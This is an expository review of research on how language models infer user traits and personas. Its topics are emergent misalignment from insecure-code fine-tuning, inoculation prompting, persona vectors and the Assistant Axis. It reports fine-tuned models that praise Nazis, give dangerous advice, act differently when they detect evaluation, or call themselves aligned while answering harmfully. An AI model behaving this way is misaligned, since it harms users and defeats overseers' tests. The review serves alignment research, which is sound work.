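A model's internal estimate of the user can affect its answers. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, derived a direction in the activations from sentences in which users described themselves as experts or novices. Steering towards expertise made answers to professional questions harder to read, and steering away made them easier. Users' statements of their race or gender also moved the activations along this direction but hardly changed the reading level of the answers. This is the reverse of the OLMo-2 result,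 since the internal estimate changed here and the measured output barely did.

Recognising a group and stereotyping it seem to rely on partly separate mechanisms. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) reports that switching off selected internal features in Gemma-2-9B reduced racial and gender stereotypes about professions without making the model worse at recognising groups from names.

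### Adapting to grammar, wording and topic

A model can adapt its grammar to the person it is talking to without inferring anything about them. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, had GPT-4o talk to itself about what makes a good day. They used 17 prompts to give the speakers different styles, and analysed 124 conversations. For each grammatical pattern in the second half of a conversation, they checked whether the other speaker had used it in the first half. They then repeated the check with a speaker from an unrelated conversation.

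For a pattern of average frequency, the odds were about 22% higher within the same conversation, compared with 26% for human telephone calls. In a larger set of conversations between two of the speakers, their grammar grew steadily more alike, with the biggest change near the start. Kandra and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o simply conditions its text on the earlier conversation, which it can access word for word. They didn't test this against other explanations, but it is enough to account for the result. After several sentences beginning with "What I love is", a model can assign that pattern a higher probability without estimating anything about who wrote them.

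The cause of a change is harder to identify when the wording is associated with a group. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two ways. One version contained features that earlier research found more common in women's language, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "lovely" and "we". The other was more direct. Across four models, the first version generally led to plainer text, most consistently in emails. GPT-4's replies to it were also less formal.

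Mirroring explained only part of this. In GPT-4, the complexity of the request accounted for at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the reply. Polite expressions were at least seven times as common in the first version of the requests as in the second, but about equally common in the replies to both. Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may be using the wording as a proxy for gender.

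Their own experiment with names counts against this. Adding an instruction to sign off with a name typical of men or women had virtually no effect on the reply. A probe could identify the name's gender from Llama's activations with 71.7% accuracy, so the activations contained some information about it. The probe for the wording reached 98.8%, which isn't surprising because the two versions contain different words. Both probes worked best at the same layer, but the two kinds of information appeared to lie in largely separate directions.

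The requests also differ in their literal meaning. In one example, the direct version told the model to compose an email, and it wrote one. The other version began "Let's compose an email together", and the model started by addressing the user and proposing a basic structure. That is a reasonable response to an invitation to collaborate, whoever sends it. The added conversation would also affect a program's measurement of the whole reply.

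Topics can have a similar effect in real conversations. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that topic predicted salary advice better than age or gender did. Where groups received significantly different salary recommendations, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged $342, but individual conversations could change the recommendation by up to $20,000. They also asked Kimi K2.6, a much stronger model, to guess seven attributes of each user. Only for gender and English proficiency did it do better than always choosing the most common answer.

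A model can still disadvantage a group by responding directly to the topics its members discuss. Younger users talk about job hunting more often, and models suggest lower salaries after such conversations, so young users can receive lower figures on average even if the model never estimates their age. But topic was only a partial proxy, since including it in the statistical analysis reduced the influence of users' demographic attributes by about 15%.

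### How similar answers can lead to different conclusions about bias

If cues act partly through their wording, two cues for the same group may have different effects. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* compares names, explicit statements and earlier conversations, each in two versions, across seven models. Answers correlated at 0.91 to 0.96 between cues, but the cues gave very different results in tests for bias, which covered 24 combinations of a task with age, gender or race. Names in the system prompt produced significant differences between groups in one combination, real conversations in nine, and explicit statements by the user in 20. At least one other cue produced exactly the same differences as real conversations in only two of those nine combinations.

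These findings are compatible because the correlation mostly reflects differences between questions. Someone with severe chest pain should see a doctor and someone with a paper cut usually doesn't need to, whatever cue the prompt contains. A test for bias measures the much smaller gap between groups on the same question.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to ten questions at rates of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. When users' names indicate their gender, the model's rates are two percentage points higher for women and two points lower for men. When users state their gender, the pattern reverses. The two cues suggest opposite gender biases, but the rank correlation between the two sets of 20 rates is still 0.98.

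Tonneau and colleagues removed much of the effect of the questions by subtracting each model's answer to the same question without a cue, which lowered the correlations. Names and explicit statements still correlated at about 0.84, but dialect correlated with the other cues at only about 0.49. The changes in answers were more alike for Black and White users given the same type of cue (0.98) than for users of the same race given different types (0.66). The format may be partly responsible, because names and explicit statements both appeared in a bracketed note about the user's details. Adding such a note could change the answers whatever it contains.

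The direction of the racial gap also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue favoured Black users while another favoured White users, and the difference was larger than the margin of error. A test that used only one cue could therefore give the wrong impression of how a model treats a group.

### Following a cue through the activations

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, examined how such cues affect the internals of five models. They used GPT-4o to write pairs of conversations on the same general topics. One conversation in each pair contained cues such as a Kwanzaa celebration, the slang phrase "no cap" or playground games, and the other contained neutral details. Both ended with a request for five film recommendations. Yan and colleagues measured how much the plots differed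 between the two lists, and how many more films GPT-4o associated with the group the cues suggested in the cued list than in the neutral one.

They tested nine kinds of cue, with 50 pairs for each: Black, Asian, White, male, female, child, adolescent, adult and older adult. Cues for Black users and for children significantly changed the recommendations in all five models, while cues for White users did so in none. Adult cues had an effect only in Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. Seven of the nine kinds changed the recommendations in each of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, six did in Mistral-7B, and four did in Qwen3-8B.

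Inference would explain the result for White cues if the models already assume a White user, as LLaMA-3.1 and OLMo-2 usually did when Tonneau and colleagues asked them to guess the user's race. A direct effect could also explain it, if the White cues mentioned things that suit the films these models recommend anyway.

To measure the internal effect, Yan and colleagues took the activations at the end of the request and calculated

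s = ‖A(cued) − A(neutral)‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖,

where A stands for the activations and the double bars give the length of a vector. They averaged s over the layers that mattered most for the cue's effect. They had found these by activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another and seeing how the output changes.

Recommendations tended to change more in conversations with a larger internal difference. The correlation between the internal difference and the change in plots ranged across the models from 0.49 to 0.82 for Black cues and from 0.39 to 0.71 for child cues. The highest correlation was 0.87, for Asian cues in Llama-3-8B. The correlation never exceeded 0.34 for White cues, which had no significant effect on the recommendations.

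Some correlation is expected, because a model computes its output from its activations and the researchers had selected layers that affect the output. The ​metric also measures only the size of the difference, so it can't show whether the activations represent a Black user or a conversation about Kwanzaa. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these possibilities and don't claim that the models infer an identity first.

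Removing the average direction for a cue tests whether that direction affects the model's answers. In Qwen3-8B, suppressing the race direction at five times the strength needed to delete it exactly reduced the share of race-associated films by 9 to 13 percentage points, whereas suppressing a random direction made almost no difference. Suppressing gender in Mistral-7B left race-associated films almost unchanged, but suppressing race in Qwen3-8B also reduced age-associated films, so the effect was not always specific to the targeted cue.

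A further experiment could keep the topic the same and vary the user's connection to it. The user could say that their family celebrates Kwanzaa, or that they are a teacher preparing a lesson about it. If the model infers the user's race, the family celebration should change the film recommendations more than the lesson does. If the model only continues the topic, both should have about the same effect.

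## Personas learned from training data instead of the prompt

A model can also learn about a persona in training. The prompt may then contain only a character's name, or nothing about a character, because the evidence is already in the weights. The same clues don't always work in both training and prompts. The lists of old bird names, for instance, had no effect as examples in a prompt but have a large effect as training data.

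### Acting on a description from training

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned base models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots. One chatbot, Pangolin, answers in German, and another, Aardvark, responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. The training data contained no examples of these chatbots' replies. In the one-step test, the prompt named a chatbot and asked it a question in English, such as a question about the weather. To answer as Pangolin, the model had to recall the description and reply in German, which the prompt never mentioned. The researchers called this out-of-context reasoning, because the model needs information that is in its training data but not in the prompt.

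The two-step test also left out the chatbot's name. The model was asked how the assistant made by a company called Latent would reply. Some training documents stated that Latent had released Pangolin and others that Pangolin speaks German, but none linked Latent to German directly.

Before fine-tuning, the largest version of GPT-3 scored an average of 2% across the seven chatbots. Training on 300 identical copies of each description raised this to at most 6%, a difference that Berglund and colleagues attribute to noise. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the score rose to 17%. Demonstrations of other chatbots' tasks did not help without paraphrases. It is unclear why paraphrasing matters so much, but word order may be part of the reason. The researchers also found that training a model on "A is B" does not make it more likely to complete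 "B is" with A. Paraphrases present the name and the behaviour in both orders.

Larger models did better. Even the smallest could recite the descriptions in response to new prompts, so their main difficulty was acting on them. The best score on the two-step test was only 9%, although GPT-3 models replied in German to most questions with one version of the prompt.

Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents about its own habits. According to the documents, the model adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) only during evaluations. After training, the model added type hints when a prompt stated or implied that it was being evaluated.

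In both experiments, the documents described the behaviour explicitly. The model had to connect a name or a situation with that behaviour, but it didn't have to work out what sort of character would behave that way.

### A simpler mechanism

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning can produce what looks like reasoning through a much simpler process than retrieving and combining facts. In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B to choose the safer of two options in many scenarios, without labelling either option as safe, and then tested whether it would describe itself as cautious. They trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to one layer of the network.

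The adapter moved the activations along almost the same line whether the model was reading a training example or a passage about the battle of Trafalgar, even though it could have changed them differently for every input. It had learned something very close to activation steering. When the researchers trained a single fixed vector instead of an adapter, the model generalised about as well. The ten words most closely aligned with the vector they extracted from one adapter included "clarinet", but most meant something like "cautious" or "reduce" in various languages.

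In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, steering a model towards a persona has the same effect as raising that persona's prior odds. Fine-tuning may therefore make a cautious character more likely in every conversation, without the model recalling any of its training examples. This explanation is less complete for behaviour that depends on a name. Wang and colleagues did not test Berglund's chatbots. In their own tasks with code names, such as "City 12345" for a real city, they decided when the trained vector applied by adding it only where the code name appeared.

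### What sort of speaker would produce the data

Emergent misalignment is a harder case because the training data doesn't describe anyone. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original experiment, which Betley and others published in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding conversations in which the assistant wrote insecure code, unasked and without a warning. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice on subjects unrelated to code. A control model trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned.

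*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) repeated the comparison with four models. The table shows average alignment scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for answers to eight open-ended questions.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
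| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Harmless fine-tuning lowered the Qwen models' scores somewhat, but fine-tuning on insecure code lowered every model's score much more. Damage to safety training can't be the whole explanation, since *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports the same effect in models that never had safety training.

According to Marks and colleagues, the unrequested flaws are evidence that the assistant is malicious, so training on them makes it act maliciously in other situations too.

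Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, show that the inferred trait need not be harmful. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a bird species and the assistant gives a name used in the 19th century but not today. On other subjects, the model then cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said the United States had 38 states, as it did from 1876 to 1889. Training on the former German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia made the model answer as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. They call this weird generalisation.

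Their explanation uses Bayes' rule, with training data in place of a prompt:

p(persona | data) ∝ p(data | persona) · p(persona),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A modern assistant would almost never give only archaic bird names, so the data strongly favour a 19th-century speaker. But they equally favour a speaker who is Victorian about birds and modern about everything else. Because both fit the data, the prior has to decide between them. Betley and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 had read many 19th-century writers and none whose century depended on whether the subject was birds. They also cite an experiment on harmful medical advice, in which a model needed larger weights to misbehave only in its training domain than to misbehave broadly. They acknowledge that this explanation came after the results and that they have no general theory of which generalisations will occur.

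In one experiment, they trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the later films. When a prompt set the year as 1984, when the first film takes place, the model sometimes adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in that film. This is difficult to explain as the spread of a trained behaviour. No training example contained such goals, so the model must have drawn on what it already knew about the character.

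A model can give the bird names little importance when it reads them in a prompt, but fine-tuning keeps adjusting the model's weights until it is likely to produce them. If adopting a 19th-century persona is the easiest way to achieve that, the model will move towards it. The fact that fine-tuning on the names produced the persona therefore doesn't show that the model would treat the same names as strong evidence in a conversation. The amount of data also differed, since the prompts contained up to 90 entries, while fine-tuning went through 208 examples three times.

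### The case against an evil persona

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that harmful behaviour learned in fine-tuning spreads to questions similar to the training data, rather than through a switch to a generally evil persona. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations for each test question were from its average activations for the training prompts. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing the data's format but not its content, for example by rewriting medical advice as computer code, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

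When Li and colleagues prompted four models to be evil, the correlation with distance averaged −0.08. With eight evil answers as examples in the prompt, it was +0.43. They conclude that fine-tuning and prompting have fundamentally different effects. However, the correlation for the evil prompt varied widely between models. It was +0.69 for Gemma-3-27B and −0.66 for Olmo-3.1-32B, almost the same as Olmo's −0.65 after fine-tuning.

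These results count against a complete change of character, but a model could infer a persona partially and show it most strongly in familiar situations. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but that synthetic instructions and responses based on the same content did. A persona account could explain this, because an unpleasant reply in the assistant's own turn is much stronger evidence about the assistant's character than an unpleasant document. The distance account could explain it equally well, because the test questions also call for replies and so resemble the synthetic data more closely than the documents.

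### Why requesting the bad behaviour weakens its spread

In another control from the original experiment, users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The assistant's responses were identical to those in the harmful dataset, but the model trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned.

Bayes' rule predicts this. If a malicious programmer is 50 times as likely as a helpful one to put a security flaw in ordinary code, one such response multiplies the odds of malice by 50. If a teacher has asked for the flaw, both programmers will supply it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change.

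Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this into a training method. They add a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. In one demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." Without that prompt, the trained model answered in English, often in capitals. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure code data almost eliminated emergent misalignment.

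Tan and colleagues offer a more mechanical explanation. Training changes the weights most when the model gives a response a low probability. If the prompt already makes the response probable, there is less pressure to change how the model behaves in general. The two explanations overlap, because a response that a helpful character would give in that context is also a probable one.

In either case, the prompt has to bring out the trait, and the experiments support this. A placebo prompt worded much like a successful one, but with no mention of errors in the code, gave no protection. In another test, the researchers first trained a small model to respond in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capital letters when told "You are Alice". "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although it doesn't mention the language. "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals, and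 the researchers could not explain why.

The method has practical limits. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, note that developers must know the unwanted behaviour before they train, and that a model may misbehave more afterwards if someone explicitly asks it to. Prompts can also fail to bring out the trait. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts intended to elicit harmful advice often didn't, perhaps because the models refused, until the researchers asked for "a villainous and wicked advisor".

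More seriously, inoculation may confine a persona to certain prompts instead of preventing the model from learning it. Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 after training it on the insecure code that users had requested for teaching. Its answers to ordinary questions were almost never misaligned, but 7.1% were misaligned when the prompt described the answer as class material. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the biographical facts about Hitler with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, models trained without this inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time, while most of the inoculated models almost never did. With the training prompt restored, those inoculated models did so nearly 100% of the time.

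The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought Hitler back at substantial rates. This instruction should have made Hitler less likely if the model were responding only to the prompt's meaning, so it seems to have responded partly to the resemblance between the prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this with evidence that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when their activations were closer to those for the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted the effect better than comparing the texts alone.

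A trained behaviour may also spread more widely when the persona it was learned under resembles the default one. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained 120 models to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts. Behaviour learned with "You are a helpful assistant" spread to many other prompts, while behaviour learned under some other prompts did not spread. The further a training prompt's activations were from those for the default prompt, the more narrowly the behaviour spread, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues interpret the distance between activations as distance between personas. However, they averaged the model's activations after it read each prompt followed by ordinary web text, so the distance may also reflect differences between prompts that are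 unrelated to character.

### Predicting how far a trait will spread

If training gives a model a persona, the trait should become more common in several domains at once. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how closely a trait's rates in different domains rise together. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba families, to be either unsafe or sycophantic. For the unsafe trait, they trained the models on bad advice about medicine or extreme sports and tested them on other subjects such as cooking and DIY. For sycophancy, they trained on legal or medical questions and tested on subjects such as finance. They also varied the training settings, including the amount of data and the learning rate, so that the models learned each trait to different degrees.

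Another model judged whether each answer showed the trait. Let p(in) be the share of answers that did so in the training domain, and p(out) the share in another domain. The researchers found that

Φ⁻¹(p(out)) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p(in)),

where α and β are constants for each pair of domains. The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into about 2, so it stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The slope β shows how much of a change in the training domain carries over to the other one. The table gives invented examples with α = −0.5.

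| Rate in training domain | Rate elsewhere, β = 0.8 | Rate elsewhere, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 62% | 46% |
| 98% | 87% | 63% |

For each of 14 pairs of domains, a single line fitted the results of all five models with an R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of at least 0.9. Changing the strength of weight decay and the rank of the adapter, two common restraints on training, altered the slopes for one Qwen model by at most 0.13. So these settings reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by making the model learn less of it.

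To test how well each line predicted results for a new model, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it without one of the models and used it to predict that model's results. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. OLMo-3-7B was one exception to the shared pattern. When it learned unsafe advice about extreme sports, its slope for medical questions was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

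The choice of layers to train made a larger difference. Mukherjee and colleagues restricted training to three consecutive layers, either near the input or near the output. For unsafe advice, training the layers nearest the output gave a lower slope in all ten pairs of domains, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within individual models. When OLMo learned unsafe medical advice, for example, its slope for extreme sports was 1.15 with the earliest layers, 0.82 with the whole model and 0.69 with the last layers. A lower slope reduces the spread only once the model has learned the trait well, as the made-up table illustrates.

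Sycophancy, by contrast, was about as frequent in a new domain as in the training domain, whichever layers the researchers trained. One would expect this of a general trait. If training shifted a single disposition by the same amount in every domain, measured on the probit scale, the slope β would be 1. The lower slopes common for unsafe advice suggest that part of what the models learned was specific to the training domain, which agrees with Li and colleagues' results on distance.

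The line predicts how much of a known trait will appear, but not which trait a model will learn from a dataset. It also can't be used until someone has measured several fine-tuned models in both domains. A developer could not have used it to predict that training on bird names would affect answers about the telegraph.

### Personas that don't hold together

A persona should also affect how a model describes itself. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets. They showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled. To measure harmful behaviour, they asked 350 other questions ten times each and counted the questions that received at least one harmful answer.

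Models trained on bad financial, medical or extreme sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials and gave harmful answers to 87% to 93% of the questions. Models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice always chose the aligned description, yet the insecure code model gave harmful answers to 65% of the questions, the legal advice model to 92% and the security advice model to 97%. When the insecure code model had to pick its own answer from a pair, it chose correctly 97% of the time if its answer was harmless, but 14% of the time if its answer was very harmful.

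These results rule out the idea that every harmful dataset teaches the same openly evil character. Each model could still have learned a persona, because a deceitful character would also claim to be aligned. But that explanation is too easy to fit to the results unless we can use it to predict which datasets will produce a deceitful character. Bad medical advice is as deceptive as bad legal advice, yet models trained on the two described themselves in opposite ways. Weckauff and colleagues suggest instead that the traits behind harmful behaviour can change separately from those behind self-description.

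Harmful training may also weaken a model's ability to play other characters. Costa and Vicente had models answer a morality questionnaire as each of 100 personas. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings in 19% of answers. This rose to 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Repeated answers from the same persona also became less consistent, but much of this loss also occurred after training on secure code, so some of it is a side effect of fine-tuning in general.

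*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) tested a clear prediction from the persona account, made in advance, and the prediction failed. Terry fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name teams from the American South as its favourites, and another to name teams from coastal states. If the models inferred what sort of person supports each team, the southern one should have become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. On nine questions chosen beforehand, both models' opinions moved away from the original's, but in similar ways. Both became more supportive of the right to bear arms, usually a conservative position, and of abortion, usually a liberal one.

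Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions, since the original model usually denied having any, or that they had become less coherent. For example, one output explained a rating on abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Supporting a team is also weak evidence about politics, because every region has fans who support each party. Asking the models where they live would help separate these possibilities. If the southern model's answer was Alabama, it had inferred a regional persona without the expected politics. If both models gave the same answer, the team names had probably not taught them a regional persona.

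## How a persona is represented inside the model

If a model infers a persona and writes accordingly, something in its activations should correspond to that persona. This internal state should be present before the reply begins, and it should be similar whether the prompt describes the character or only gives clues. Changing it should change answers on subjects the prompt never mentioned. Most experiments test only some of these predictions.

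### Reading a state and changing it

A probe that can distinguish an accountant's prompts from a gambler's may only be detecting the words "accountant" and "gambler". *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) mentions this problem and also notes that a powerful enough probe may learn the distinction itself, even if the model doesn't represent it. Researchers check for the second problem with control tasks, described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), in which they give words random labels and train the same probe to predict them. If the probe succeeds, its accuracy on the real property is weak evidence that the model represents that property.

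A better test of whether the model represents a persona would be to train the probe on explicit descriptions of the persona, then apply it to text that only hints at it, such as remarks about savings and leases. The probe could not then succeed just by detecting the word "accountant". Even if it did succeed, researchers would still need an intervention, such as steering, to show that the model uses the information.

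*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) lists three concerns about interventions: they may fail to change their target (effectiveness), work in a way that the network normally doesn't (faithfulness), or change other things too (selectivity). If adding a "caution" direction makes a model recommend fixed-rate mortgages, the direction can cause cautious advice, but a prompt telling the model to act as an accountant might produce the same advice through a different mechanism. If removing the direction while the prompt is in place made the caution disappear, that would be better evidence that the prompt works through the direction.

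Andreas's small network, trained on an invented encyclopedia, passed a probing test and a steering test, but it had to represent only three types of author. A language model in practical use has to represent many more characters, along with everything they talk about.

### A map of 275 characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped how Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B represent different characters. They drew up 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to oracle and hive, with five system prompts for each. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Combining every prompt with every question gave 1,200 responses per role.

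Lu and colleagues used another model to classify each response as playing the role fully, playing it partly while still identifying as an AI, or not playing it. They discarded the last group and kept the other two separate. For each role, they averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens in each group of responses. Each model answered the same questions in every role, so the averages should differ mainly because of the role. This produced 377 to 463 vectors per model.

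Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. Although the activations have thousands of dimensions, only 4 to 19 components, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variance between roles.

The first component was nearly the same in all three models. The roles' positions along it correlated at more than 0.92 between any two models. Bards and ghosts were towards one end, and reviewers and consultants were towards the other. The default assistant was very close to the consultants' end, but nearer the middle on the other leading components, which varied more between models. The second component was similar in Qwen and Llama, where it ran from hives and swarms to teenagers and amateurs, but different in Gemma.

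Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis:

Assistant Axis = average activations as the default assistant − average over the fully played roles.

This direction closely resembles the first component. However, the activations come from text the model wrote in character, so they may also reflect the character's style. For example, part of the axis could be the difference between a bard's verse and a consultant's reports.

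Lu and colleagues also chose the roles to be as varied as possible. In 18,777 assistant responses from ordinary chats, the persona components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. They think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses. Personas can still matter, because a direction along which activations vary little can have a large effect on the output.

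The components of Gemma's public base model were nearly identical to those of the post-trained model. This fits the persona selection model, but the evidence is limited because the base model was reading responses that the post-trained model had written and didn't have to produce the characters itself. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides separate evidence for an early origin. It reports that directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy change most early in a base model's training and are refined after that.

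### Moving a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues steered the models along the axis to test whether it affects behaviour. They used 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models usually adopt while still identifying as an AI. When told it was a debugger and asked its name, Qwen replied that it was Qwen. When also steered away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. A model given the role of economist and steered the same way said it was born in São Paulo.

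The prompt supplied the profession, but neither the prompt nor the axis specified a name or birthplace. Weakening the assistant persona seems to let the model develop the other character more fully. With stronger steering, the debugger became C-17, a coder who prays to "the god of the code", and Llama and Gemma also became mystical and theatrical. Steering this strong may put a network into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce.

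Steering towards the assistant had the opposite effect. Prompts that asked for a harmful persona led to harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question alone. Steering considerably reduced the harmful rate with persona prompts, usually without making the model refuse. For example, a model prompted to play an eco-extremist recommended boycotts instead of sabotage. This comes close to the removal test, since the persona prompt remained but had less effect. However, the steering may have strengthened the assistant's usual restraint without removing the extremist persona.

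Lu and colleagues also developed a gentler intervention, activation capping, which acts only when the model moves too far from the assistant. With h for the activations, v for the Assistant Axis and τ for the limit, they replace h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position on the axis. If v has a length of 1 and the limit is 5, a position of 7 stays the same, while a position of 3 moves up to 5. Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama in this way reduced harmful responses to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

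The axis measures how far a model is from its default persona, not which character it is playing. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon prompt led to more harmful answers. Across all roles, a reply's distance from the assistant correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers in the next reply.

### Features for particular characters

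To find more specific states, researchers use sparse autoencoders. These networks break a model's activations down into a sum of directions, using only a few at a time from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers interpret it by looking at the texts in which it is most active.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a search through 2.1 million features of GPT-4o. The researchers fine-tuned the model on bad advice and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most on a set of test questions. They steered the model with each feature and kept the ten that most strongly controlled harmful behaviour. The original GPT-4o gave harmful answers when steered towards the strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, and the fine-tuned models gave less harmful answers when steered away from it.

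In ordinary text, this feature is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It is also strongly active on jailbreak prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona, so prompting and fine-tuning seem to use some of the same internal mechanisms. But activity on those prompts doesn't prove that the feature causes the model's replies to them, and the steering experiments didn't test this because they used ordinary questions.

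The features seem to represent parts of a character rather than whole characters. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. None of the fine-tuned models matched the behaviour produced by any single feature. A feature can also become more active without any visible effect. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, but the model gave no harmful answers on the main test. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* extends the search to features whose activity falls after training on bad advice.

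Claude Haiku normally answers "How old are you?" by explaining that it is an AI. In an experiment reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers strengthened a single feature associated with preschool children, and the model replied, "I'm 5 years old!" Preschool features also influence whether the model treats the answer to a mathematics problem as unknown. They therefore affect two quite different behaviours, as one would expect of a persona.

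A state that causes the reply should also be detectable before the reply starts. A persona vector is a steering direction for one trait, computed from responses that show the trait and responses that don't. In Anthropic's *persona vectors*, system prompts encouraging evil behaviour activated the "evil" vector before the model began to respond, and the vector's activity predicted how evil the response would be. The vector can't have been detecting the response's wording, which didn't exist yet, but it might have been detecting the prompt's wording. That is less likely if, as Marks and colleagues report, examples in the prompt and training data can shift the same vectors.

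In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) used this method to show people a chatbot's predicted traits before they talked to it. They took the scores from the last token of the system prompt in a small Llama model. People's judgements differed from these scores on 11 of the 15 traits analysed, but this doesn't show that the scores predicted the chatbot's behaviour better than people did.

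Researchers have also studied what happens to the assistant when a model plays someone else. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma-3-4B's features when it answered as the assistant, when it played four assigned personas (including a janitor and a dog called Poppy), and when it wrote stories. The personas shared between 24 and 44 features with the assistant, depending on the layer, while the stories shared at most seven. This suggests that an assigned persona builds on the assistant instead of replacing it. However, the assistant and the personas answered mostly the same messages, while the stories responded to a different kind of request. Danilov and colleagues removed features that depended on the exact wording of the instructions, but some of the overlap could still come from the shared task of replying to a user.

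### How an estimate changes during a story

A persona inferred from clues should change as new clues arrive. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) tracked a similar process in Llama-3.1-8B as it read short stories. After each sentence, the researchers asked the model to rate the story from 0 to 10 for qualities such as happiness, sadness and fear. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole and recovered when he rescued frightened creatures trapped further down.

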